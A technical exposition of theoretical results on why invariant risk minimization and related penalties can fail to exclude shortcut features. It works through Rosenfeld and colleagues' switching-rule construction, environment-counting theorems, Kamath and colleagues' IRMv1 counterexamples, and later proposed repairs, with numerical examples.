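The tied classifiers in the last section fail on feature values, or combinations of values, that never occur in training. Theorem 6.1 of Rosenfeld and colleagues does not depend on such a gap. In their model the features follow Gaussian distributions, so every combination of values has positive density in every environment and the supports overlap completely. They still construct a classifier that differs from the optimal invariant predictor on only a tiny fraction of the training data, yet follows the shortcut features on nearly every input from a sufficiently different environment.

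### The model and the switching rule

The earlier formula for the optimal invariant predictor came from this model, which in full is

$$z_c\sim\mathcal N(y\mu_c,\sigma_c^2 I),\qquad z_e\sim\mathcal N(y\mu_e,\sigma_e^2 I),\qquad x=f(z_c,z_e)$$

As before, $\eta$ is the probability that the label $y$ is +1, and only $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ differ between environments. There are $d_c$ invariant features and $d_e$ shortcut features, all independent given the label. The function $f$ maps the features to the input and may be arbitrarily complicated, as long as different feature values never produce the same input. The learner has unlimited data from $E$ training environments and knows which environment each example came from.

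In wildlife photographs, $z_e$ could be a long list of numbers describing the background, and $\mu_e$ could be the average of $z_e$ for one kind of animal at one camera site. The proof assumes exactly opposite means for the two labels only to simplify the algebra, and it carries over to arbitrary means and to other distributions that concentrate around their mean.

The construction starts by drawing balls in the space of shortcut features. Each training environment gets one ball around $\mu_e$ and one around $-\mu_e$, both with radius $\sqrt{\epsilon\,\sigma_e^2 d_e}$ for some chosen $\epsilon>1$. Call the union of all these balls $\mathcal B$. The representation is

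$$\Phi_\epsilon(x)=\begin{cases}(z_c,\,0)&\text{if } z_e\in\mathcal B\\(z_c,\,z_e)&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The classifier on top adds up $\beta_c\cdot z_c$, $\beta_{\text{ERM}}\cdot(\text{second part})$ and $\beta_0$, and predicts the sign of the total. Here $\beta_c=2\mu_c/\sigma_c^2$ and $\beta_0=\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$ are the weights of the optimal invariant predictor, and $\beta_{\text{ERM}}$ contains the shortcut weights that minimize the average training loss. The second part is zero inside the balls, so the classifier is the optimal invariant predictor there and the ERM solution elsewhere. In the photograph example, the prediction depends on the background only if it does not resemble any of the known sites.

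With $\sigma_e=1$ in every environment, and with

$$p_\epsilon=\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{d_e}{8}\min\{\epsilon-1,(\epsilon-1)^2\}\Big),\qquad q=\frac{2E}{\sqrt\pi\,\delta}\,e^{-\delta^2},$$

the theorem makes four claims:

- The switching rule's IRM penalty is at most of order $p_\epsilon^2\,(c_\epsilon d_e+\overline{\|\mu\|^2})$, where $c_\epsilon$ depends only on $\epsilon$ and $\overline{\|\mu\|^2}$ is the average squared length of the training means.
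- The rule matches the optimal invariant predictor on at least a fraction $1-p_\epsilon$ of the training data, and ERM on the rest.
- In a new environment whose mean lies at least $(\sqrt\epsilon+\delta)\sqrt{d_e}$ from every $\mu_e$ and every $-\mu_e$, for some $\delta>0$, the rule matches ERM on at least a fraction $1-q$ of inputs.
- If the new environment also reverses the training correlations strongly enough, the rule's error there exceeds $0.975-q$.

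### Why the training data hardly reveal the switch

Suppose there are $d_e=1000$ shortcut features and $\epsilon=1.5$. The squared distance between a training point and its mean is a sum of 1,000 independent terms that average 1 each, so it is about 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. Nearly all points therefore lie in a thin shell about 31.6 from the mean. The ball's radius is $\sqrt{1500}\approx 38.7$, so a point falls outside only if its squared distance is at least 11 standard deviations above average. The theorem bounds the fraction of points outside by $e^{-31.25}$, or about $2.7\times10^{-14}$. This bound is loose, and a sharper standard one gives about $3\times10^{-21}$.

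The effect depends on having many independent shortcut features. With $d_e=100$ and $\epsilon=1.5$, the theorem guarantees only that at most 4.4% of the training data falls outside the balls. The exact fraction is just under 0.1%, which would still show up in a dataset of a few thousand images. If backgrounds vary in only 20 independent ways, the fraction rises to about 7%, however many pixels the images have.

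Rosenfeld and colleagues take the gradient in the IRM penalty with respect to all the classifier's weights rather than a single multiplier. Points inside the balls contribute nothing to this gradient, because the shortcut weights are multiplied by zero there and the invariant weights are already optimal. Points outside contribute in proportion to their frequency, and the penalty squares the gradient. In the example, the proof's explicit bound is about $10^{-23}$.

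Because of the square in the penalty, the penalized objective can be lower for the switching rule than for the ideal one. If ERM has a lower average loss on the rare points, as Rosenfeld and colleagues expect, switching there lowers the risk by an amount proportional to $p_\epsilon$ and adds a penalty of only $\lambda$ times an amount proportional to $p_\epsilon^2$. For any fixed $\lambda$, the reduction in risk exceeds the added penalty once $d_e$ is large enough. The original IRM constraint, which corresponds to an infinite $\lambda$, would still exclude the rule if the data were unlimited, because the best shortcut weights on the rare points differ between environments, which makes the penalty tiny but not zero.

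### What happens in a distant environment

With $\delta=3$ and $E=10$ training environments, the theorem requires the new mean to be at least about 134 away from every training mean and from its negative. The rule then matches ERM on all but about 0.05% of inputs.

The proof requires a much larger distance than necessary. It encloses each ball in a half-space and uses the probability that a test point falls inside that half-space, which depends on the test distribution's spread in only one direction. The variance in that direction is 1, but the proof takes it to be $d_e$. At a distance of 134, the edge of the half-space is therefore about 95 standard deviations away, and practically no test point reaches it.

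A direct calculation gives a better estimate of the distance needed. If the new mean lies a distance $D$ from a training mean, the average squared distance of the test points from that training mean is $1000+D^2$. At $D=30$ this is 1,900, with a standard deviation of about 75, while the ball's squared radius is 1,500. A distance of about 28 is enough to keep the share of test points inside any of the 20 balls below 0.05%.

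This makes the result stronger than stated in the paper, which covers training means drawn from a Gaussian distribution. If each coordinate of the means has variance 1, two such means are typically about $\sqrt{2000}\approx45$ apart. A new environment drawn in the same way would then be far enough for the rule to switch, although the theorem's condition requires it to be three times as far. The result still depends on how much the environments differ. With a variance of only 0.04 per coordinate, a new mean would typically be about 9 away, nearly all test points would fall inside a ball, and the rule would behave like the ideal one.

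A larger $\epsilon$ makes the departures in training rarer but enlarges the balls, so a new environment must be further away before the rule switches. The table below uses $d_e=1000$, $E=10$ and $\delta=3$. Its last column gives the distance at which at most 0.05% of test points fall inside the balls.

| $\epsilon$ | Ball radius | Training data outside the balls, at most | Distance in the theorem | Distance by direct calculation |
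|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 34.6 | 0.67% | 130 | 21 |
| 1.5 | 38.7 | $2.7\times10^{-14}$ | 134 | 28 |
| 2 | 44.7 | $5\times10^{-55}$ | 140 | 37 |
| 3 | 54.8 | $3\times10^{-109}$ | 150 | 49 |

With 1,000 features, the fraction outside the balls can be made tiny without requiring the new mean to be unusually far away. With 20 features, $\epsilon=4$ brings that fraction below $10^{-7}$, but the new mean must then be about 12 away, roughly twice the typical separation of 6.3.

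### When matching ERM means failing

Matching ERM does harm only if ERM's shortcut weights mislead in the new environment. The theorem guarantees this under further conditions. ERM's weights must be reasonably good in every training environment, in the sense that for some $\gamma<1$

$$\beta_{\text{ERM}}\cdot\mu_e\ \geq\ (1-\gamma)\,2\|\mu_e\|^2\quad\text{for every training environment } e$$

The best shortcut weights for environment $e$ alone are $2\mu_e$, so $\gamma$ measures how far ERM's compromise falls short of them. The new mean must also be a reversed mixture of the training means, $-\sum_e\alpha_e\mu_e$. (The proof needs the $\alpha_e$ to be non-negative, which the theorem does not list.) Finally, the reversal must be strong enough to overwhelm the invariant features:

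$$\sum_e\alpha_e\|\mu_e\|^2\ \geq\ \frac{\|\mu_c\|^2/\sigma_c^2+|\beta_0|/2+\sigma_{\text{ERM}}}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{ERM}}$ is the standard deviation of ERM's score for a given label. By the inequality, the average score is at least two standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, so ERM misclassifies at least 97.7% of inputs. The switching rule can do better only on the fraction $q$ of inputs where the two differ.

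Suppose each of the ten training means is the sum of a shared vector of length 31.6 and an environment-specific vector of the same length, and all these vectors are orthogonal to one another. Suppose also that the labels are equally common and that a classifier using only the invariant features can achieve an error of 2.3%. ERM's shortcut weights are then twice the average training mean, and $\gamma=0.45$. If the new mean is the negative of that average, the left side of the inequality is 2,000 and the right side is about 128. The new mean is 30 from the nearest ball's centre, which is far enough by the direct calculation but not by the theorem's. The switching rule and the optimal invariant predictor both have an error of 2.3% in training. In the new environment, the switching rule's error rises above 99.9%, while the optimal invariant predictor's error stays at 2.3%.

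An exact reversal of a single training environment does not cause this failure. If the new mean is $-\mu_1$, the backgrounds look like those of the first training environment and only their labels have changed. The inputs therefore fall inside the balls, where the rule ignores the background. The Colored MNIST test environment is an example, since it pairs familiar colours with the opposite labels. The theorem concerns environments whose combinations of shortcut features look unlike those of any one training environment, even if each feature's value is familiar.

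### How much data it would take to notice

At a frequency of $2.7\times10^{-14}$, a sample needs about $3.7\times10^{13}$ examples to be expected to contain one input on which the two rules use different formulas. A billion photographs would contain such an input with a probability below 1 in 30,000. For $\epsilon=1.5$, the required number grows as $e^{d_e/32}$, so every 100 additional shortcut features multiply it by about 23. Rosenfeld and colleagues say in their conference slides that the two rules are totally indistinguishable if the number of samples grows only polynomially in $d_e$.

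More data would not necessarily favour the ideal rule, either. If ERM has the lower average loss on the rare inputs, a sample that includes many of them would give the switching rule the better training score. The invariance penalty would favour the ideal rule only if the sample were large enough to estimate how the best shortcut weights for these inputs vary between environments.

All of this applies to random samples from the training environments. An observer who can choose the inputs may need only a few. An observer who controls the features could keep the animal fixed, move the background away from all the known sites, and see whether the prediction changes. Without such control, photographs from one distant site would be enough, since the rule uses the background on nearly all of them. The observer would then need labels or some other reference to recognize the predictions as wrong.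 An observer who could read the representation might also find the switch, which has to encode the positions of 20 balls.

### Other penalties and attempted repairs

Only the claim about the penalty depends on IRM, so Rosenfeld and colleagues extend the theorem to other objectives by replacing that step. Risk extrapolation, for instance, penalizes the variance of the risk across environments. The optimal invariant predictor has the same risk in every environment, and the switching rule's error rate differs from that risk by at most $p_\epsilon$. The variance of the error rate is therefore at most $p_\epsilon^2/4$, or about $1.8\times10^{-28}$ in the example.

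The same reasoning applies to any objective that averages a bounded quantity over the training data. Changing the rule on a fraction $p$ of inputs changes such an average by at most a constant times $p$, however badly the rule behaves on those inputs.

Khezeli, Blaas and colleagues (2021) reply directly to the construction in *On Invariance Penalties for Risk Minimization* and trace the small penalty to the Gram matrix, whose entries are the average products of pairs of the representation's coordinates. Under the switching rule, the shortcut coordinates are zero on almost all the data, so their entries in the matrix are of order $p_\epsilon$. The original penalty, in its squared-loss form, multiplies the error in the weights by this matrix before squaring, so errors in the shortcut weights add almost nothing to the penalty. Their replacement penalty multiplies by the matrix's square root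 instead. For squared loss, this replacement equals the classifier's excess risk over the best classifier for that environment on the same representation.

On the switching rule, this excess risk is of order $p_\epsilon$ instead of $p_\epsilon^2$. With unlimited data, the penalty and the saving would then shrink at the same rate, so a moderate $\lambda$ could be enough to make the ideal rule preferable. This doesn't help with realistic samples, because the new penalty is the same for both rules if no training point lies outside the balls. Khezeli and colleagues prove that their method recovers the invariant features, but only for linear representations, which exclude the switching rule. The guarantees that *Iterative Feature Matching* (2021) and *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023) later gave for similar Gaussian models are also for the linear case.

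*What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (2023) attributes IRMv1's known failures to its restriction to linear predictors and proposes a method without that restriction. Its experiments on failure cases repeat a Colored MNIST scenario from Kamath and colleagues and do not test this construction. Allowing a nonlinear predictor would not by itself expose the switching rule if the objective still averages over the training data.

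A guarantee would need a condition that also holds on the rare inputs. Arjovsky's thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021), contains a theorem with such a condition. Suppose that at every value of the representation, the label's distribution differs by at most $\delta_{\text{inv}}$ between any two environments under consideration, and the expected training loss is at most $\delta_{\text{err}}$. If no loss exceeds $C$, the test loss is at most $\delta_{\text{err}}+C\delta_{\text{inv}}$. The switching rule violates the condition at values outside the balls, but this barely affects an average over training data. Arjovsky acknowledges that the condition can't be verified without further assumptions, because it includes environments the learner has not seen.

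Another possible remedy is to forbid representations complex enough to contain the switch. Rosenfeld and colleagues list this as an open question and suggest that limiting the complexity of $\Phi$ might allow some improvement over ERM in the nonlinear case.

### From existence to trained networks

The theorem proves that the switching rule exists and nearly satisfies the IRM objective, but it gives no reason to think that training would find it. Points outside the balls are rare, and on a sample with none, the switching rule and the ideal one have the same loss and the same gradients with respect to the classifier's weights, so the loss does not favor the switching rule. A trained network's behavior on unfamiliar backgrounds then depends on its architecture and training procedure, and the theorem makes no assumptions about either.

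In the numerical case with ten training means, the penalized IRM objective would rank plain ERM above both the switching rule and the ideal rule for any ordinary $\lambda$. Plain ERM makes practically no training errors, and its IRM penalty is close to zero because changing the weights hardly affects a loss that is already near zero.

Other work comes closer to the question of what training produces. *Malign Overfitting* (2022) proves, for linear classifiers with more parameters than training examples, that in certain settings with two environments, any classifier that separates the training data with a sufficient margin has, with probability at least 99%, a worst-case error of at least one half. This result covers every learning method that fits its training data in that way, whereas Theorem 6.1 exhibits a single bad solution. A different algorithm, which doesn't always separate the data,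 succeeds in the same settings. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2021) examines trained networks and reports that methods which seek the same distribution of representations in all environments usually achieve it across the training environments, but not across training and test environments together. We would expect this pattern if such failures were common, but it is not evidence of a switch like the one in the proof, because a representation can fail to carry over in many other ways.

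One could object that the training environments may barely overlap, and that the representation can then in effect memorize them. This happens when the means vary as much as individual points do. Each environment then occupies its own thin shell, and a sample from one will practically never contain a point typical of another. The environments still overlap in the strict sense, because the densities are positive everywhere, but that overlap is of little use here, as in the second theorem of Aaronson and colleagues.

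The proof requires the test environment to be far from the training environments, but the training environments can be close to each other. If all ten had nearly the same mean, their balls would nearly coincide, and the rule would still switch in a distant test environment. Whether the gap between training and test makes the result artificial depends on what one expects of IRM. IRM was meant to perform well in environments unlike the training ones, so a failure there is relevant even if no method could have done better. But someone who wanted to know whether IRM can exploit environments that share the same feature values would learn little from this result.

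### Whether invariance adds anything once environments cover the space

In the linear version of the model, IRM succeeds once there are more training environments than shortcut features, because each environment rules out some of the remaining solutions. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that this counting argument fails for nonlinear representations. Additional environments add balls, and the rule behaves well only near them. IRM could reliably exclude the rule only if the training environments covered approximately the whole space of possible environments. The paper argues that ERM would then do just as well, as would distributionally robust optimization, which minimizes the worst risk over the observed environments, so IRM would be unnecessary.

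Recent summaries are similarly cautious. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls invariance "one bias among many" in large networks and notes that a shortcut can look invariant when the environments do not vary the right factors. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) states that IRM degrades outside its assumed regime and that its gains over ERM are often not reproducible.

The argument about coverage is weaker than the theorem, however, because the training data can cover every value of the shortcut features without covering every environment. If a test environment exactly reverses the correlation in a training environment, every background is familiar, but ERM would keep using the old correlation and could be wrong on nearly every input. The optimal invariant predictor and the switching rule would be unaffected. Colored MNIST, where ERM fell well below chance, has the same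 structure. ERM becomes a safe substitute only if the training environments also include the reversed correlations, in proportions that make the shortcut useless on average.

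## Proofs that shortcut classifiers can pass the invariance test

The switching rule in the last section is hard to notice because it ignores the shortcut on nearly all training inputs. A classifier can also use the shortcut on every training input, make fewer training errors because of it, and still pass the invariance test. This can happen when there are too few environments and the shortcut happens not to vary among the ones the learner has seen. It can also happen when the environments would expose the shortcut, but the weaker test that people run in practice misses it.

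### A shortcut that looks stable in two environments

Rosenfeld and colleagues study the first problem in the Gaussian model from the last section. They now assume that the input is a linear mixture of the features and that the learner considers only linear representations.

Suppose the labels +1 and −1 are equally common, every feature has variance 1, and the single invariant feature $z_c$ has mean $y$. Two shortcut features have means $y\cdot(2,0)$ in the first environment and $y\cdot(0,2)$ in the second. For example, in wildlife photographs, vegetation might separate two kinds of animal at one camera site and lighting might at the other.

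The best weight on a feature with mean $ym$ and variance $v$ is $2m/v$. The first shortcut feature therefore has a best weight of 4 in the first environment and 0 in the second, and the other feature has the reverse. A representation that keeps both features separately fails the invariance test. Their scaled sum, however, is

$$s=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},$$

which has mean $\sqrt2\,y$ and variance 1 in both environments. Its best weight is 2.83 in both, so the representation $(z_c,s)$ passes the test, and so does $s$ alone.

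| Rule | Error in either training environment | Error in a new environment with mean $(-2,0)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature alone | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Shortcut sum $s$ alone | 7.9% | 92.1% |
| Both together | 4.2% | 71.8% |

In the new environment, the mean of $s$ is $-\sqrt2\,y$. When the label is +1, the combined rule's average score drops from 6 to −2, with a standard deviation of about 3.5, so most of its predictions have the wrong sign.

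No other analysis of these two environments could expose the shortcut. Let $t=(z_1-z_2)/\sqrt2$, whose mean is $\sqrt2\,y$ in the first environment and $-\sqrt2\,y$ in the second. A world in which $s$ is an invariant feature and $t$ is the only shortcut would produce the same data. In that world, the rule with a 4.2% error is the optimal invariant predictor, and a learner that dropped $s$ would make almost four times as many errors for no benefit. The learner could determine which world it is in only by using outside knowledge, such as a reason to distrust the background.

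If the third environment were also used for training, $s$ would fail the invariance test, because its best weight there is −2.83. No other combination of the two shortcut features could pass in its place, because $b_1z_1+b_2z_2$ has the same mean in all three environments only if $2b_1=2b_2=-2b_1$, which makes both weights zero.

The third environment makes $s$ fail only if its mean lies off the line through the other two means in the plane of shortcut features, because $s$ measures position perpendicular to that line. An environment with mean $(3,-1)$, which is on the line, would look quite unlike the other two, but $s$ would again have mean $\sqrt2\,y$ and would still pass.

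### Counting environments

Theorem 5.1 of Rosenfeld and colleagues generalizes this example. Write a linear representation as $\Phi=Az_c+Bz_e$, so that $B=0$ means it contains no shortcut feature. The theorem has two parts:

- If $E>d_e$, then under conditions that exclude special arrangements of the environments, every representation that passes the invariance test with a nonzero classifier has $B=0$.
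- If $E\leq d_e$ and the environment means are linearly independent, some representation with $B\neq0$ passes, and its best classifier has a strictly lower training risk than the optimal invariant predictor.

For the second part, the proof looks for a direction $p$ of length 1 in the space of shortcut features such that

$$p\cdot\mu_e=\sigma_e^2\,\tilde\mu\quad\text{for every training environment } e,$$

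with the same number $\tilde\mu$ each time. This amounts to one linear equation per environment, and linearly independent means guarantee a solution. The feature $p\cdot z_e$ then has mean $y\sigma_e^2\tilde\mu$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$. Both can change between environments, but the best weight is always $2\tilde\mu$. The classifier has a lower risk because it uses everything the optimal invariant predictor uses and one informative feature more.

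As a corollary, the best solution of the IRM objective is the optimal invariant predictor if and only if $E>d_e$. With $d_e$ or fewer environments, even a perfect optimizer with unlimited data would return a predictor that relies on the shortcut.

The first part is easiest to see when all variances are equal. A representation then passes only if $B$ sends every training mean to the same point, which means it sends the difference between any two means to zero. Once there are $d_e+1$ means in general position, their differences span the whole space of shortcut features, so $B=0$.

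When the variances differ, the published threshold is too low by one. The theorem also requires a condition on the variances. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect this condition to fail only in negligibly rare cases, but it always fails with exactly $d_e+1$ environments. Take one shortcut feature, with mean $y$ and variance 1 in the first environment and mean $2y$ and variance 3 in the second. When the label is +1, the mixture $(1+\sqrt2)z_c+z_e$ has a mean of 3.41 and a variance of 6.83 in the first environment, and a mean of 4.41 and a variance of 8.83 in the second. The variance is exactly twice the mean in both environments, so the best weight on the mixture is 1 in both, and the mixture passes the invariance test even though $E=2$ and $d_e=1$. Its training errors are 9.6% and 6.9%, compared with 15.9% for the optimal invariant predictor. One more environment in general position would exclude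 the mixture.

Theorem 5.3 covers a classifier that uses the shortcut and nothing else. If $E\leq d_e$ and the means are linearly independent, the classifier based on $p\cdot z_e$ alone passes the test. It also makes fewer errors than the optimal invariant predictor in every training environment where

$$\sigma_e\tilde\mu>\frac{\|\mu_c\|}{\sigma_c}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 2\sigma_e\tilde\mu\,\frac{\|\mu_c\|}{\sigma_c}\geq|\beta_0|.$$

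The first inequality requires the shortcut direction to separate the labels better than all the invariant features together. In the worked example, it is $1.41>1$. The second inequality is easy to meet unless one label is much more common than the other, and $\beta_0=0$ when the labels are balanced.

The harm a shortcut can cause after passing the test depends on $\tilde\mu$, which generally shrinks with more environments. If the variances are 1 and the means are orthogonal with length $m$, then $\tilde\mu=m/\sqrt E$. With $m=2$ and an invariant mean of 1, the shortcut alone predicts better than the invariant feature for up to three environments and equally well for four. With 100 environments and at least 100 shortcut features, a shortcut still passes, but adding it to the invariant feature lowers the training error only from 15.9% to 15.4%.

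In high dimensions, $\tilde\mu$ becomes small only with far more environments than most datasets have. With 1,000 shortcut features and ten environments whose means have variance 1 in each coordinate, as in the last section, $\tilde\mu$ is about 10, and the shortcut alone makes practically no training errors. A correlation common to all the environments may not weaken at all as environments are added. If every mean contains the same vector of length $c$, orthogonal to the parts in which the means differ, $\tilde\mu$ never falls below $c$ while $E\leq d_e$.

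Rosenfeld and colleagues checked the threshold on simulated data with three invariant and six shortcut features. The invariant features alone allowed 71.9% accuracy, and the shortcut features allowed 99.8% in familiar environments. They trained with the IRM objective on increasing numbers of environments, repeating the experiment five times, and then tested with the shortcut correlations reversed. With up to six environments, IRM mostly did as badly as ERM. With seven or more, it came close to the optimal invariant predictor. A few runs succeeded at exactly six, perhaps because the shortcut solution is then a single point that an optimizer can easily miss. IRM often collapsed to the ERM solution unless they tuned the penalty strength and learning rate carefully.

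An earlier theorem by Arjovsky and colleagues required roughly $d-r+d/r$ environments, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions and $r$ is the rank of the representation. For photographs, that number grows with the number of pixels. The newer count depends only on how many independent ways the shortcuts can vary, but few datasets come from more sites than they have independent background features.

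In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) obtain a matching condition for regression, that there be at least one more environment than shortcut dimensions. They treat this as sufficient but not necessary, since fewer environments can be enough if the shortcuts vary in only a few directions. They also warn that a shortcut direction can stay almost unchanged across environments that differ greatly in other respects. In the worked example, a third mean very close to the line through the first two would rule out $s$ in theory, but detecting this would take an enormous sample.

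### A relaxed test that more environments do not fix

The theorems so far concern the full invariance test. IRMv1 relaxes it by checking only rescalings of the predictions. Kamath and colleagues show that this relaxed test can accept a shortcut predictor that the full test rejects, and that adding environments of the same kind doesn't help.

The example is the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, except that the digit bit $x_1$ differs from the label 10% of the time instead of 25%. The colour bit $x_2$ differs from the label 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in the test environment. The digit therefore predicts the label better than the colour does in both training environments, which might be expected to make the problem easier.

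For squared loss, a predictor $f$ passes the relaxed test if $\mathbb{E}_e[(f(X)-Y)f(X)]=0$ in every training environment. Let $f=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and let $a$ and $b_e$ be the average values of $x_1Y$ and $x_2Y$. Here $a=0.8$, while $b_e$ is 0.6 and 0.5 in training and −0.8 in the test environment. The condition becomes

$$\big(w_1^2+w_2^2-a\,w_1\big)+b_e\,w_2\,\big(2a\,w_1-1\big)=0.$$

The left side is linear in $b_e$, so if it is zero at two values of $b_e$, the contributions of both brackets must be zero, and the condition holds for every $b_e$. One way to satisfy this is $w_2=0$, which gives the predictor that always outputs zero and the ideal predictor $0.8x_1$. The other is $w_1=1/(2a)=0.625$, which gives $w_2=\pm0.331$. The solution with positive $w_2$ outputs 0.96 when both bits are +1, and 0.29 when the digit bit is +1 and the colour bit is −1.

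| Predictor | Loss, first training environment | Loss, second training environment | Loss, test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full invariance test | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Relaxed test | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The relaxed test selects a predictor that gives colour a larger weight than ERM, which trains without the test, and performs worse in the test environment. The IRMv1 solution moves smoothly from the ERM predictor to this one as the penalty grows, so a stronger penalty makes the predictor rely more on colour.

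The shortcut predictor passes because two errors cancel. In the first training environment, the average label is 0.95 when both bits are +1 and 0.38 when only the digit bit is +1. The predictor outputs 0.96 and 0.29, which is slightly too high in the first case and too low in the second. Scaling the outputs up would help one case and hurt the other by the same amount. The full test checks each output value separately, and it rejects the predictor because the average label when the output is 0.29 is 0.38 in the first environment and 0.50 in the other.

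Kamath and colleagues prove in Proposition 5 that any two distinct environments of this kind determine which predictors pass each test, so adding more doesn't change which ones pass. More environments can change which passing predictor has the lowest training loss, but only if they shift the average reliability of the colour enough. The shortcut predictor's loss is $0.25-0.165\,b_e$, which stays below the ideal predictor's 0.18 as long as colour disagrees with the label less than about 29% of the time on average.

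The extra solutions exist only if the digit disagrees with the label less than 14.6% of the time (or more than 85.4%). The noise in the original Colored MNIST is above the 14.6% threshold, so the relaxed and full tests agree there, and success on that dataset did not reveal the failure. With logistic loss, the usual choice for classification, the same failure occurs when the noise is below about 7.7%.

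Except for the zero predictor, these predictors differ only in confidence. The sign of their output follows the digit, so each misclassifies exactly 10% of inputs in every environment. The shortcut does harm if someone uses the outputs as probabilities, but checking only accuracy would show no difference between these predictors, even with labelled data from the test environment.

To see whether the same problem occurs in real training, Kamath and colleagues trained small networks on Colored MNIST images with squared loss, using 100 random combinations of settings for each method. On the original dataset, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. On the version with less digit noise, the two did about equally well, although the exact solutions predict that IRMv1 would do worse. For both methods, the run with the best training objective on this version had a test loss near that of always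 outputting zero. The failure was more visible in networks that processed shape and colour separately, particularly when colour was the invariant feature and shape the shortcut. It was generally harder to see with logistic loss.

### Small samples and exact invariance

Exact tests can also fail on finite samples. Kamath and colleagues start from three environments where the digit disagrees with the label exactly 25% of the time and colour disagrees 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. Enforcing the relaxed test exactly then selects the ideal predictor. They then shift the digit rates to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1% and the colour rates by similar amounts, roughly the error expected from samples of about 7,500. The best weight on the digit becomes 0.510, 0.490 and 0.498 in the three environments. Since no single weight is exactly right in all of them, the only predictor that passes is the one that always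 outputs zero.

The full test has the same weakness, because small errors in the measured correlations make every informative representation look slightly unstable. A soft penalty avoids the problem if it is not too large. With a moderate penalty, IRMv1 behaved almost the same in the shifted environments as in the exact ones, but its output dropped abruptly to zero as the penalty grew. A learner therefore has to set the penalty high enough to discourage shortcuts and low enough to tolerate sampling error, and Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it from the training data.

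### Two invariant predictors, and training prefers the worse one

Even with unlimited data and the full test, invariance may not determine which predictor is best. In the family of environments behind Kamath and colleagues' Proposition 6, two features $x_1$ and $x_2$ take the values −1, 0 and 1. In every environment, the average label is $0.3x_1$ given $x_1$ alone and $0.3x_2$ given $x_2$ alone, so both $f_1=0.3x_1$ and $f_2=0.3x_2$ are invariant. The relation between the label and the pair of features changes across environments, so no invariant predictor can use both.

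The environments also differ in how often $x_2$ is informative. It equals zero with probability $\tfrac13+2\theta_e$, where $\theta_e$ lies between $-\tfrac16$ and $\tfrac13$, and a value of zero says nothing about the label. The values of $x_1$ are always equally likely. The squared-error losses are

$$R_e(f_1)=0.47,\qquad R_e(f_2)=0.47+0.09\,\theta_e.$$

If $\theta_e$ is negative in every training environment, $f_2$ has a lower training loss than $f_1$ in all of them, so IRM selects $f_2$. In new environments with $\theta_e$ close to $\tfrac13$, $x_2$ is almost always zero and the loss of $f_2$ approaches 0.5, no better than always outputting zero, while the worst-case loss of $f_1$ is 0.47.

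More training environments with negative $\theta_e$ wouldn't help, because almost any two environments already identify the invariant predictors. (Kamath and colleagues give general conditions under which invariance in training carries over to new environments.) Neither feature is a shortcut in the usual sense, because each keeps its own relation to the label. IRM fails because it uses training risk to choose between them, and the frequency of the informative values can shift.

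Requiring the joint distribution of the prediction and the label to be the same in every environment would be stricter, and would reject $f_2$ and select $f_1$ here. But no predictor could meet that requirement when one environment contains more cows than another.

### What later penalties repair

Two later proposals fix the relaxed test by comparing the environments directly. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) keeps the IRMv1 penalty and adds the variance of the risks across environments, the penalty used in risk extrapolation. In the two-bit example, the shortcut predictor's risks in the two training environments are 0.15 and 0.17, while the ideal predictor's are both 0.18, so requiring equal risk excludes the shortcut. Chen, Zhou and colleagues prove that the two penalties together recover exactly the predictors that the full test accepts, for every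 level of digit noise in the two-bit family.

Tuning IRMv1 could not have achieved this, because the shortcut predictor and the ideal one both have a penalty of zero, and the shortcut predictor has the lower training loss. The shortcut predictor therefore scores better whatever weight the learner puts on the penalty.

Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, trace the failure to the form of the relaxed condition, which requires the average of $fY$ to equal the average of $f^2$ within each environment. For the shortcut predictor, both averages are 0.70 in the first training environment and 0.67 in the second. Because both averages change together, the predictor meets the condition in each environment even though its relation to $Y$ has changed. Their replacement, MRI-v1, requires the average of $fY$ to be the same in every training environment. In the two-bit example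 that average is $a\,w_1+b_e\,w_2$, which stays constant only if $w_2=0$.

Unlike IRM, MRI-v1 assumes that the label frequencies and the distribution of the invariant features stay the same across environments. For linear predictors, it removes every shortcut when there are more training environments than shortcut features and the environments vary in general enough ways. With fewer environments, it fails as the other methods do. In the worked example, the distribution of the sum $s$ given the label is exactly the same in both training environments, so comparing the environments cannot rule out $s$.

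A classifier can also have a tiny IRM penalty because its training loss is close to zero, as plain ERM did in the last section. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) prove in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* that if the total training loss is at most $\delta$, the squared gradient in the IRMv1 penalty is at most $2L\delta$, where $L$ limits how fast the gradient can change for that representation. If the loss is exactly zero, the classifier also passes the full invariance test.

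Yoshida and Slavakis propose squaring the gradient for each example before averaging, then emphasizing the environments where the result is largest. They report better results than earlier IRM variants on synthetic and image data. But the new penalty is also zero for a classifier with no loss on any training example, and not zero for the ideal predictor when labels are noisy. In the two-bit example, the penalty would be 0.23 for the ideal predictor and zero for a predictor that always outputs zero.

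The table below shows whether each test, applied exactly and with unlimited data, rejects the bad predictor in each case.

| Bad predictor | Relaxed test | Full invariance test | Equal risks | MRI-v1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-bit shortcut predictor | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $f_2$ in Proposition 6 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sum $s$, trained on two environments | No | No | No | No |
| Shortcut classifier with zero loss on all training data | No | No | No | No |

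Only the first failure comes from the relaxation. In the second, invariance alone is too weak a criterion, and also requiring equal risks across environments helps. However, this requirement would also exclude a good predictor if some environments had noisier labels than others. In the last two cases, no comparison of the training environments could reveal the shortcut.

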